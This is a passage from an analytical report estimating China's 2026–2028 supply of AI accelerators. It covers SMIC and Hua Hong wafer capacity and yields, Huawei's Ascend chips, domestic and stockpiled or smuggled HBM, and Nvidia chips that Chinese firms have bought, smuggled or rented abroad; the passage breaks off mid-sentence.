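With any of these corrections, the 950s would still need far fewer than 60,000 wafers a month. Even with twice the assumed defect rate and no salvage of defective dies, they would need about a sixth of that capacity. The capacity figure is a larger source of uncertainty than these corrections.

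### How many wafers SMIC can process

Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these estimates conservative. If the 2026 figure is for the end of the year, the average for that year is closer to 52,000.

Other figures are much lower. A Nikkei report cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) gives fewer than 20,000 wafers a month for the whole country in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. The bank UBS estimates 30,000 to 50,000 a month for everything at 28 nanometres and below, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*, and SMIC's 7-nanometre lines can be only part of that. Some of the disagreement may come from counting installed capacity rather than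 current output, which can be lower, but a threefold gap is too wide for that alone to explain.

Phone chips make the difference matter. At 70 percent yield, a wafer provides about 320 chips the size of a Kirin 9020, so every 10 million phones take 2,600 wafers a month. Huawei ships phones in the tens of millions. Suppose it needs 40 million of these chips in a year:

| Product | Wafers a month |
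|---|---|
| 1.07 million Ascend 950s, with packaging losses | 4,400 |
| 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, with packaging losses | 6,300 |
| 40 million phone chips | 10,400 |
| Total | 21,100 |

This is about a third of the 2026 capacity that Patel and colleagues estimate, but slightly more than the total output that Nikkei reported. Cambricon and other designers would also need wafers.

Huawei could free up wafers for AI chips by shrinking its phone business. Each wafer used for phone chips could instead produce about 25 Ascend 950s, and Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for Huawei to keep making mobile chips in large numbers. Huawei does have a commercial reason, since small dies yield well and sell in volume. China would not run short of phones, because Xiaomi and Oppo can still have their processors made at TSMC.

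Patel and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck for Ascend production and that memory would be scarcer. They write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions" of Ascend dies per month. They must mean per year, since 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size even if every die worked. Their conclusion still holds after this correction, because at the yields above, 20,000 wafers a month would provide 3.4 million good 910C dies a year, or 12 million of the smaller dies for the 950.

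By July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter. That figure covers the whole company, including its older processes, but it doesn't suggest much idle equipment. Memory and wafer capacity can each be the tighter limit for different companies if Huawei gets most of the wafers it wants and smaller designers wait for the rest. In 2026, memory is probably still the tighter limit for Huawei, but wafers may well be for a start-up with no priority at SMIC.

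SMIC is also no longer the only possible supplier. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* says that Hua Hong may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, which could be enough for all the 950s at the yields above. SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong on government orders, according to Ahmad and Wagner. A factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips was due to start production by the end of 2025, with two more to follow, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TrendForce (2025). Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates such factories itself and has bought more than $9 billion of equipment for them. Those purchases show Huawei's intent but are little evidence of how many working dies the factories produce.

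### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei did not have to rely on SMIC's yields in 2024 and 2025, because in 2024 it bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Officially, TSMC was supplying Sophgo, so the restrictions on Huawei did not stop the order.

The 2.9 million dies that Patel and colleagues count would fill at least 36,000 wafers. A total of $500 million works out to just under $14,000 a wafer, or less if some dies failed and TSMC had to process more wafers, so the two estimates are compatible. At 18 percent yield, SMIC would have needed about 200,000 wafers to make the same number of good dies, or 17,000 wafers a month for a year.

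TSMC's dies fit both the 910C, which uses two, and the older 910B, which uses one. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips contain about two million dies. Even if a fifth of the packages failed, TSMC's dies alone could have supplied both years, so the shipments are weak evidence of how many dies SMIC can make.

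SMIC was making dies at the same time, and Patel and colleagues expected it to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, more chips than Huawei had the memory to complete. Some of the 910Cs built in 2026 probably use dies left over from this production or from TSMC. If so, the estimate of 6,300 wafers a month in the table above is too high. In September 2025 the same analysts thought TSMC's dies would run out within nine months, and Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei will use up its stock in 2026.

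Other Huawei products may still come from TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC has made Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor on a 5-nanometre process, which is more advanced than anything SMIC offers. Although such products are not AI chips, having TSMC make them leaves more of SMIC's capacity for Ascends.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's LogicFolding technique splits a circuit between two logic dies and bonds them face to face, so that a signal can travel a short vertical distance instead of crossing the die on a long wire. This shortens the slowest path, which allows a higher clock speed, and the circuit needs fewer of the amplifiers that push signals along long wires. The solder bumps in ordinary stacked memory are too large for this, so Huawei needs hybrid bonding, which joins tiny copper pads directly.

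Huawei is using partial two-layer folding in its 2026 Kirin phone chip and reports 54 percent higher density, 41 percent lower power and a 13 percent higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI's version of the roadmap shows the Ascend 990, due in 2030, as the first folded Ascend.

The delay makes sense given SMIC's yields. If a factory bonds two whole wafers, it cannot stop bad dies from landing on good ones, so the yield of a stack is the square of the yield of one die, before any bonding failures. That is 49 percent for phone chips (0.70 × 0.70) and about 12 percent for 400-square-millimetre dies. At 12 percent, two wafers that would have provided 100 good dies separately provide about 18 good stacks, containing 36 dies. A factory can instead test the dies first and bond only the good ones, but it then has to place each die individually with great precision. Heat is another difficulty, because an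 Ascend draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip.

Even with perfect bonding, LogicFolding does not increase the number of transistors SMIC can make. A folded chip fits more transistors into the same footprint, but each layer still uses wafer area. Folding improves speed, power use and package size.

Huawei's density targets need care for the same reason. Epoch AI gives the 2031 target as 400 million transistors per square millimetre, and Ahmad and Wagner give it as 295 million. These are the same target counted by different methods. The unfolded 2025 chip shows the same ratio, with 155 million by Huawei's method and about 114 million by the standard one. Both target figures divide the transistors in all the layers by the area of a single footprint. Counted Huawei's way, a stacked AMD accelerator due in 2026 reaches 460 million.

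The machines for LogicFolding are easier to import than advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI lists the main steps and which of them export controls cover:

| Step | Main suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical holes through the silicon | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam only |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
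| Aligning and temporarily bonding wafers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding tested dies | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

"No" means that the controls do not list that type of machine. American suppliers still need a licence to ship anything to an advanced Chinese factory, so the gap matters most for European suppliers such as Austria's EV Group and the Dutch company Besi. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, although Besi also sells equipment for other kinds of packaging. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

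Epoch AI thinks the uncontrolled machines are enough for two layers. A third layer would depend more on the vertical holes, because signals have to pass through the middle die. The controls already cover much of the equipment for making these holes. Extending the controls to wafer bonders would affect Huawei's plans for 2030 but would barely change how many dies SMIC can make before then.

### Chinese lithography machines

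All of China's advanced chips still depend on DUV machines from ASML. Reuters reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, was the first to begin series production of a Chinese immersion DUV machine (Potkin, 2026). The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers roughly 130 a year.

The first machines are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT for testing. Tom's Hardware reports that the design can print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and reach 7 nanometres with multiple patterning. An earlier version that SMIC began testing in 2025 was compared with a machine ASML introduced in 2008. Aishengna has not published the machine's speed or alignment accuracy. It imports many critical components from Japan, and supplier delays limited production in 2026.

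If they worked, 20 Chinese machines could support roughly 28,000 advanced wafers a month, a serious addition to SMIC's capacity. This estimate assumes that each wafer needs 50 immersion exposures and that each machine handles 165 wafers an hour, half the speed of ASML's best, for 60 percent of the time. Each machine would then make about 71,000 exposures a month, enough for 1,400 finished wafers. Results from the factory tests matter more than the number of machines delivered, because a machine that aligns its layers poorly could run at full speed and still produce few working dies.

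China has made more progress with other chipmaking equipment than with lithography. In 2025, domestic suppliers provided more than 40 percent of the etching and thin-film deposition equipment China bought, but 18 percent of the lithography equipment, and most of the domestic lithography equipment was for older chips and packaging. Quadruple patterning uses a lot of etching and deposition, so this progress helps SMIC get more out of the ASML machines it already has.

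EUV machines would let SMIC print its finest layers in far fewer steps, but China has no working one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generates EUV light. The prototype had not exposed a wafer by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

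Chinese EUV light sources are still far less powerful than those used in production. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, and ASML's production machines use about 600. A wafer needs a fixed dose of light, so exposing it with a 15-watt source would take about 40 times as long as with ASML's. Langdao Silex expects to reach mass production in three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade. A complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and moving stages, so even on the company's schedule, EUV would not affect Ascend production before about 2030.

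Controls on older machines could affect SMIC much sooner. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC. It would also ban servicing the machines they already own and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in December, when it was still a proposal, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

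A sales ban would slow SMIC's expansion from 60,000 wafers a month towards 80,000, while a servicing ban could reduce the capacity it already has. Chinese factories have prepared by hiring outside engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market. These measures might keep the machines running, but with worse alignment or more downtime. If poor maintenance raised the defect rate from 0.26 to 0.52 defects per square centimetre, SMIC would get about a third as many good 950 dies from the same number of wafers.

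## Estimating the supply of high-bandwidth memory

Huawei's 2026 accelerators use memory from several sources. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each source could supply:

| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 | Ascend 910C | 280,000 |
| More of that stockpile, left over because Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 150,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
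| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |

The total of 1.5 million matches the number of chips that Huawei expected to ship, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. This match supports the total more than the individual rows, some of which are based on weak evidence. Half of the chips have no HBM, and only 240,000 use HBM made in China.

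### Why stacked memory is hard to make

A stack of HBM starts as wafers of DRAM. The manufacturer etches thousands of holes through each die, fills them with copper and grinds the wafer down to tens of micrometres. It then stacks eight or twelve dies on a base die, which passes data to the processor, and joins the layers with tiny solder bumps.

The copper columns allow a very wide connection to the processor. A stack's bandwidth is

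bandwidth = data connections × bits per second on each ÷ 8.

HBM3 has 1,024 data connections that each carry up to 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of 819 gigabytes per second. An ordinary server memory module has 64 connections and would deliver 51 gigabytes per second at the same speed per connection.

| Generation | Data connections | Approximate bandwidth per stack (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 0.4–0.5 |
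| HBM3 | 1,024 | 0.8 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 1.2 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 2 or more |

The 910C gets its 3.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth from eight stacks, or 0.4 from each, which is what HBM2E provides. The 950DT gets 4 terabytes per second from four stacks, or 1 from each, which is more than standard HBM3 can provide.

A manufacturer loses parts at two stages, first when it tests the individual dies and then when it stacks them. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that about 35 percent of CXMT's HBM dies work and that 70 percent of its eight-layer stacks survive assembly. The overall yield is then

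0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25 percent.

The first of these yields is low partly because HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and must meet stricter performance limits. Mature factories reach 85 to 90 percent on ordinary DRAM of the same generation. In the second stage, heat stresses the thin dies, which can crack or warp, and some joints fail. One failure can waste the whole stack, so taller stacks yield less. If every layer is equally likely to succeed, a 70 percent yield for eight-layer stacks implies that each layer succeeds about 95.6 percent of the time. At that rate, 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would work. Even the leading manufacturers struggle with cracking and heat in twelve-layer HBM4.

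In Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), two people familiar with CXMT's production gave a similar overall yield for HBM3E, 20 to 30 percent. They put SK Hynix's yield at around 70 percent.

### The stockpile from 2024

Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each in the last months of 2024, before the American rule on HBM took full effect. A 910C needs eight of them, so the stockpile was enough for

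13,000,000 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips

before any losses. Epoch AI gives a range of one to two million Ascends, which also allows for the older 910B and its smaller memory.

Huawei has already used most of this stockpile. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of it, or 10.4 million stacks, and that 80 percent of Huawei's packages work. By the end of 2025, Huawei had built roughly 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but making them would have used 7.6 million, because a failed package wastes its memory. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses.

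This remainder is sensitive to both assumptions because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Huawei could build only 150,000 more 910Cs if it got 70 percent of the stockpile instead of 80, and 410,000 more if it got 90 percent. Changing the packaging yield by ten percentage points has the same effect.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei could make it last longer by building fewer 910Cs, but it can't easily use the old stacks in newer chips. Most of them are eight-layer HBM2E from Samsung, which hold 16 gigabytes each. The 950DT holds four stacks, and even its smaller version needs 24 gigabytes per stack. Four of the old stacks would give it 64 gigabytes of memory and about 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, the same bandwidth as the cheaper 950PR.

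The December 2024 rule was therefore slow to affect production. It covers HBM2E and everything better, so Huawei can't legally replace its stockpile, but it could keep building 910Cs through 2025 and much of 2026 with memory it already had. The rule affected chip design sooner, and by early 2026 Huawei was mass-producing an accelerator that didn't need HBM.

### What CXMT and XMC can produce

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 10 percent of global revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but it has used very little of its capacity for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect that to change quickly:

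| End of year | CXMT's total DRAM capacity (wafers a month) | Capacity for HBM (wafers a month) | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

A monthly rate reached in December is a poor guide to output earlier in the year. It also takes about five months to turn a new wafer into a finished accelerator, so only wafers that CXMT started before August 2026 count towards that year's chips. Epoch AI finds that adjusting for both reduces the 2026 estimate from 360,000 wafers (30,000 a month for twelve months) to about 90,000.

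The number of chips those wafers can supply depends on the size of the memory die. Suppose it is 120 square millimetres:

- About 530 dies fit on a wafer, and at 35 percent yield 185 of them work.
- Those make 23 stacks of eight, of which 16 survive assembly.
- From 90,000 wafers, CXMT gets 1.4 million good stacks.
- Epoch AI assumes that Huawei receives 75 percent of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, which it puts at a tenth of CXMT's. That gives Huawei 1.2 million stacks.
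- With four stacks per chip and 80 percent of packages working, Huawei can finish about 245,000 950DTs.

This is very close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. The yields Reuters reported would give 200,000 to 300,000. A larger die would reduce the number, since fewer would fit on a wafer and a larger share would have defects.

News reports from the second half of 2026 describe a much slower start. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making HBM3E, in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could come in 2027. (Risk production is a trial run before the process is fully proven.) In late October, one Reuters source said CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. On November 25, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing,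 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

If these reports are right, CXMT seems unlikely to have produced 1.4 million good stacks by the end of 2026. It may have made some HBM3 as well as HBM3E, but Wang and colleagues wrote in June that it was still struggling to stabilise its supply of eight-layer HBM3. Every 100,000 good stacks are enough for about 20,000 950DTs, so a few hundred thousand would support tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 now looks too high for 2026. The capacity forecast could still be roughly right, because wafers started in the autumn won't become finished chips until 2027.

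### Replacing the stockpile in 2027

Huawei will need much more Chinese memory in 2027 just to maintain its output. By Epoch AI's figures, the 910Cs and 950DTs built in 2026 use about 107 million gigabytes of HBM, including packaging losses. If CXMT expands as Wang and colleagues forecast, and yields stay at 25 percent, Chinese manufacturers could supply Huawei with about 118 million gigabytes in 2027. That would barely replace the stockpile and smuggled memory used the year before. If the expansion runs six months late, they could supply only about 72 million, a third less than Huawei used in 2026.

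The number of chips would also depend on which model Huawei made. With 118 million gigabytes of memory, it could finish about 660,000 of the 144-gigabyte 950DT, or 330,000 of the 960DT, which needs twice as much.

By the same calculation, Huawei would receive about 210 million gigabytes a year by 2028, as much as the entire 2024 stockpile. This estimate assumes that yield doesn't improve, so it may be too low. If CXMT's yield reached 50 percent, still well below SK Hynix's, the supply would double. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's output will fall to 65 percent by then as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it.

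These forecasts also depend on CXMT choosing to make HBM. Ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and earns higher margins. A global memory shortage raised CXMT's operating margin to about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026, when almost all of its sales were ordinary DRAM. In its listing prospectus, CXMT sets aside 29.5 billion yuan ($4.1 billion) for production lines, technology upgrades and research, and the prospectus doesn't mention HBM.

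Wang and colleagues nevertheless forecast a large shift to HBM because they expect the government to push for it. State-backed investors own more than 30 percent of CXMT, and accelerator makers badly need the memory. Their figure of 100,000 wafers a month is therefore partly a prediction about government policy. If ordinary DRAM stays this profitable, CXMT could expand its HBM lines more slowly without leaving capacity idle.

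### How far behind Chinese HBM is

CXMT's HBM is also less advanced than its competitors'. One of Reuters' sources said its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in testing. Four standard HBM3 stacks would give a 950DT about 3.3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth instead of the advertised 4. Huawei may avoid this shortfall with a custom interface, which Wang and colleagues expect it to develop with CXMT.

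Samsung is selling HBM4 and has sent customers samples of its successor, HBM4E. Reuters concludes that CXMT is at least one generation behind in commercial production, while Epoch AI estimates that China is two generations behind. The estimates differ partly because CXMT's latest product can be classified by its name or by its performance.

Wang and colleagues think CXMT may skip HBM3 and focus on HBM3E, which customers will want more in 2027. That would make its memory more competitive, but CXMT would be attempting a harder product before mastering the easier one. They see fewer obstacles in assembly than in making the DRAM dies, since Chinese packaging companies face fewer export restrictions. CXMT can in theory move to its next DRAM process without EUV lithography, as Micron did at that stage, though the larger dies in HBM would make the transition harder.

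Longer-term forecasts assume that CXMT will expand much faster after 2028. Epoch AI reports that analysts expect its total DRAM capacity to triple by 2030. Starting from 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, this would mean more than a million. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to add 70,000 to 85,000 a year and reach 500,000 by the end of 2028. To triple by 2030, it would then have to add about 275,000 in each of the next two years. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, Chinese manufacturers together reach two million wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Those 600,000 wafers a month would be 18 times the HBM capacity Epoch AI expects China to have at the end of 2026.

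### Slower memory and Huawei's own brands

HiBL 1.0 is Huawei's name for the slower memory in the 950PR, and HiZQ 2.0 is its name for the faster memory in the 950DT. Huawei designed both, according to *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026), a report in China's *National Business Daily*.

Huawei has not said who manufactures either of them. Epoch AI thinks HiBL could come from CXMT and is closer to LPDDR than to HBM, partly because a purported photograph of the 950PR shows the memory too far from the logic dies for ordinary HBM. Huawei was also mass-producing the chip in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR. A custom design between the two is also possible. This would explain how Huawei can ship large numbers of chips with "HBM" while no Chinese company makes ordinary HBM in volume.

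CXMT should easily be able to supply the 950PR's memory. The 750,000 chips need 96 million gigabytes, or 120 million after allowing for packaging losses. At the yields above, a wafer of HBM provides about 384 gigabytes (16 stacks of 24), so a wafer of ordinary DRAM should provide at least 1,150. CXMT would need no more than about 8,700 wafers a month, less than 3 percent of its average capacity in 2026.

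Huawei can therefore make many more accelerators without waiting for Chinese HBM, as long as customers want the slower ones. Epoch AI saw no sign that Huawei planned to use slow memory in later chips, but the September 2026 roadmap includes a 960PR with only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth. New model designs or better inference software could make slow memory more useful, though they would also help Nvidia's customers.

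### A wider connection

Huawei is also working on HBM with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4. It will present the design at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) in San Francisco on February 16, 2027. IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026) gives the paper's title from the draft programme. The design has 64 channels, built-in memory controllers and five layers joined by hybrid bonding, the solderless method that Huawei also uses for LogicFolding.

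A memory stack can make up for slower connections by having more of them. To deliver 1 terabyte per second, a stack with 1,024 connections has to run each at 7.8 gigabits per second, while one with 4,096 can run each at about 2. This could suit China, whose DRAM is behind on speed but which can still import most of the tools for hybrid bonding. China also has some experience with hybrid bonding, since the memory maker YMTC uses it for flash memory.

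Yield is likely to be the main difficulty. Huawei's design bonds whole wafers, so a bad die in any layer can ruin the stack. If each of the five layers had the 35 percent yield that Wang and colleagues estimate for CXMT's HBM dies, only about 0.5 percent of the stacks would work (0.35^5). At a mature yield of 87.5 percent, about half would work. Memory makers can repair some faults with spare cells, but Huawei would still need a much higher die yield than CXMT seems to get now for HBM. Bonding whole wafers also requires extremely flat surfaces and precise alignment.

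王 notes that SK Hynix expects hybrid bonding to reach large-scale use in HBM4E or HBM5, so Huawei is attempting a technique that the market leader has not yet widely adopted. Nobody outside Huawei seems to know whether the design is meant for a planned Ascend chip. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, says it is unclear how close the technology is to commercial production.

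CXMT will present memory research at the same conference, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). A conference paper usually shows that a team has built and measured a working chip, but not that a factory can make millions of them. Huawei's design is therefore not a reason to raise estimates of memory supply for 2027.

Huawei's later Ascend chips will need better memory. The company is targeting a memory bandwidth of 14.4 terabytes per second for the Ascend 970. Epoch AI infers from this that Huawei expects its suppliers to make memory between HBM3E and HBM4 in performance by the end of 2028.

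### Smuggled memory

Smuggling is the least certain part of the supply. Epoch AI bases its estimate on the published monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly supplied restricted HBM to China. It attributes revenue above the usual level to smuggled HBM, converts it to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte, and assumes that Huawei received 80 percent. This gives enough HBM for 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and says to treat it as a scenario. The distributors' sales could have risen for other reasons, and the estimate would miss any HBM smuggled through other sellers.

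The estimate depends heavily on the assumed price. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026). If a unit is a 24-gigabyte stack, the new price is about $167 per gigabyte, eleven times the $15 that Epoch AI assumed. If the distributors had charged that much throughout 2026, the same revenue would account for only about 7,000 chips. They probably charged less, since middlemen take a share and the price rose over the year. But using a fixed $15 while prices were rising rapidly probably overstates how much memory reached China.

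The price increase suggests that demand has grown faster than the illicit supply. Reuters' sources say that memory from unofficial channels can cost several times more. The global shortage may account for part of the increase, because HBM is scarce even for legal buyers. Wang and colleagues point out that manufacturers also have less reason to risk breaking the rules for Chinese customers because of the shortage, although they believe that some Chinese companies still obtain HBM3.

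The same report by The Information says that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. If that is true, Huawei doesn't expect Chinese manufacturers to provide enough HBM for its main chip of early 2027, which would fit with CXMT's slow start. The foreign memory would also make the 960DT expensive. At $4,000 for each 24-gigabyte stack, the memory for one chip would cost $48,000, more than Huawei was charging for a complete 950DT in September.

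The evidence of smuggling is thin. The Information's report relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes, seizures or company names, according to TechRadar, as quoted by Stan. The Information also said the full extent of the smuggling was unclear. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. The teardown that found SK Hynix memory in a 910C doesn't contradict SK Hynix's claim, because the stacks could have reached Huawei through other companies.

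## Counting Nvidia chips in China and rented abroad

An Nvidia accelerator comes with memory attached, so each one a Chinese lab obtains adds computing power without using SMIC's wafers or CXMT's memory. Chinese companies have bought these chips legally, acquired smuggled ones and rented others in data centres abroad.

The table adds up legally purchased, rented and smuggled chips. The figures for purchased and rented chips come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which relies largely on Epoch AI's data for the purchases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) provides the figure for smuggled chips. The H200 row is a rough calculation from reported deliveries.

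| Source | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 2020–22 | 198,000 | 62,000 | |
| A800, 2022–23 | 121,000 | 38,000 | |
| H800, 2022–23 | 116,000 | 116,000 | |
| H20, 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | |
| AMD chips | 35,500 | 22,000 | |
| All legal purchases to 2025 | 1,966,000 | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| H200, delivered in 2026 | 30,000–100,000 | 30,000–100,000 | none calculated |
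| Smuggled, 2024–25 | 466,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Rented abroad | unknown | 1,030,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

The central estimates add up to about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly half of them rented. The two largest entries, for smuggled and rented chips, are also the least certain. ChinaTalk's own total, which includes Chinese-made chips, is 2.8 million, about two-thirds of it foreign. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* reached almost the same total by estimating how much computing China's AI companies need. Its author calls this method less precise and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

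### Legal purchases up to 2025

Nvidia could sell the A100, released in 2020, to Chinese customers until October 2022. It then made two versions for China, the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections to other chips. The United States restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, stayed within the new limits by doing arithmetic much more slowly but kept very fast memory.

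Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024, according to a Bloomberg report in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Epoch AI gives the same figure for all the Nvidia chips legally delivered to China that year. ChinaTalk counts 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, when the United States began requiring a licence for them. An H20 reaches 296 teraflops in dense FP8, so the conversion is

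1,495,000 × 296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 224,000 H100-equivalents.

The H20s count for far more when measured by memory bandwidth. Each reads 4 terabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3.35, so together they match the bandwidth of nearly 1.8 million H100s. They add a lot of capacity for running models but much less for pretraining. Without the H20s and AMD's chips, legal purchases come to only about 217,000 H100-equivalents. Still, DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models mainly on H800s and H20s, according to the think tank IFP.

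The A100 figure is the least certain of the figures for legal purchases. Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, so analysts have to estimate China's share. Nvidia designed the later models specifically for China, which makes their sales easier to trace in its accounts.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI combines two estimates of chip smuggling. The first starts from publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduces this number to allow for false or overstated allegations, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

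The detection rate is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate from alleged cases. Epoch AI assumes that 10 to 80 percent of smuggled chips have been detected, with a median of 25 percent. Each detected chip represents four smuggled chips at the median rate, ten at 10 percent, and 1.25 at 80 percent.

ChinaTalk estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's total is higher, partly because it thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth more than two H100s. The two estimates are closer in the number of chips, at 378,000 and 466,000.

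Court documents support much smaller quantities. In the Hao Global case, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. The largest case has not been proven in court. Its indictment accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, and specifically alleges that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. If these servers contained the mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes for the whole case, they held about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

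Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing processors could be in China, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none are.

Government trade statistics provide a partial check on smuggling estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the Supermicro case's price of about $17,700 each. Some of these servers may not have contained restricted chips, and others may already be counted in the alleged smuggling cases. The gap makes smuggling in the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents more plausible,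 but it can't show whether the total is closer to 300,000 or 700,000.

### Licences and deliveries since July 2025

The US stopped blocking H20 sales in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. Chinese authorities cited security concerns about Nvidia's products and also want to reduce the country's dependence on American technology.

The same thing happened with the more powerful H200, which has the H100's arithmetic rate and more memory. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) lists three conditions for a licence:

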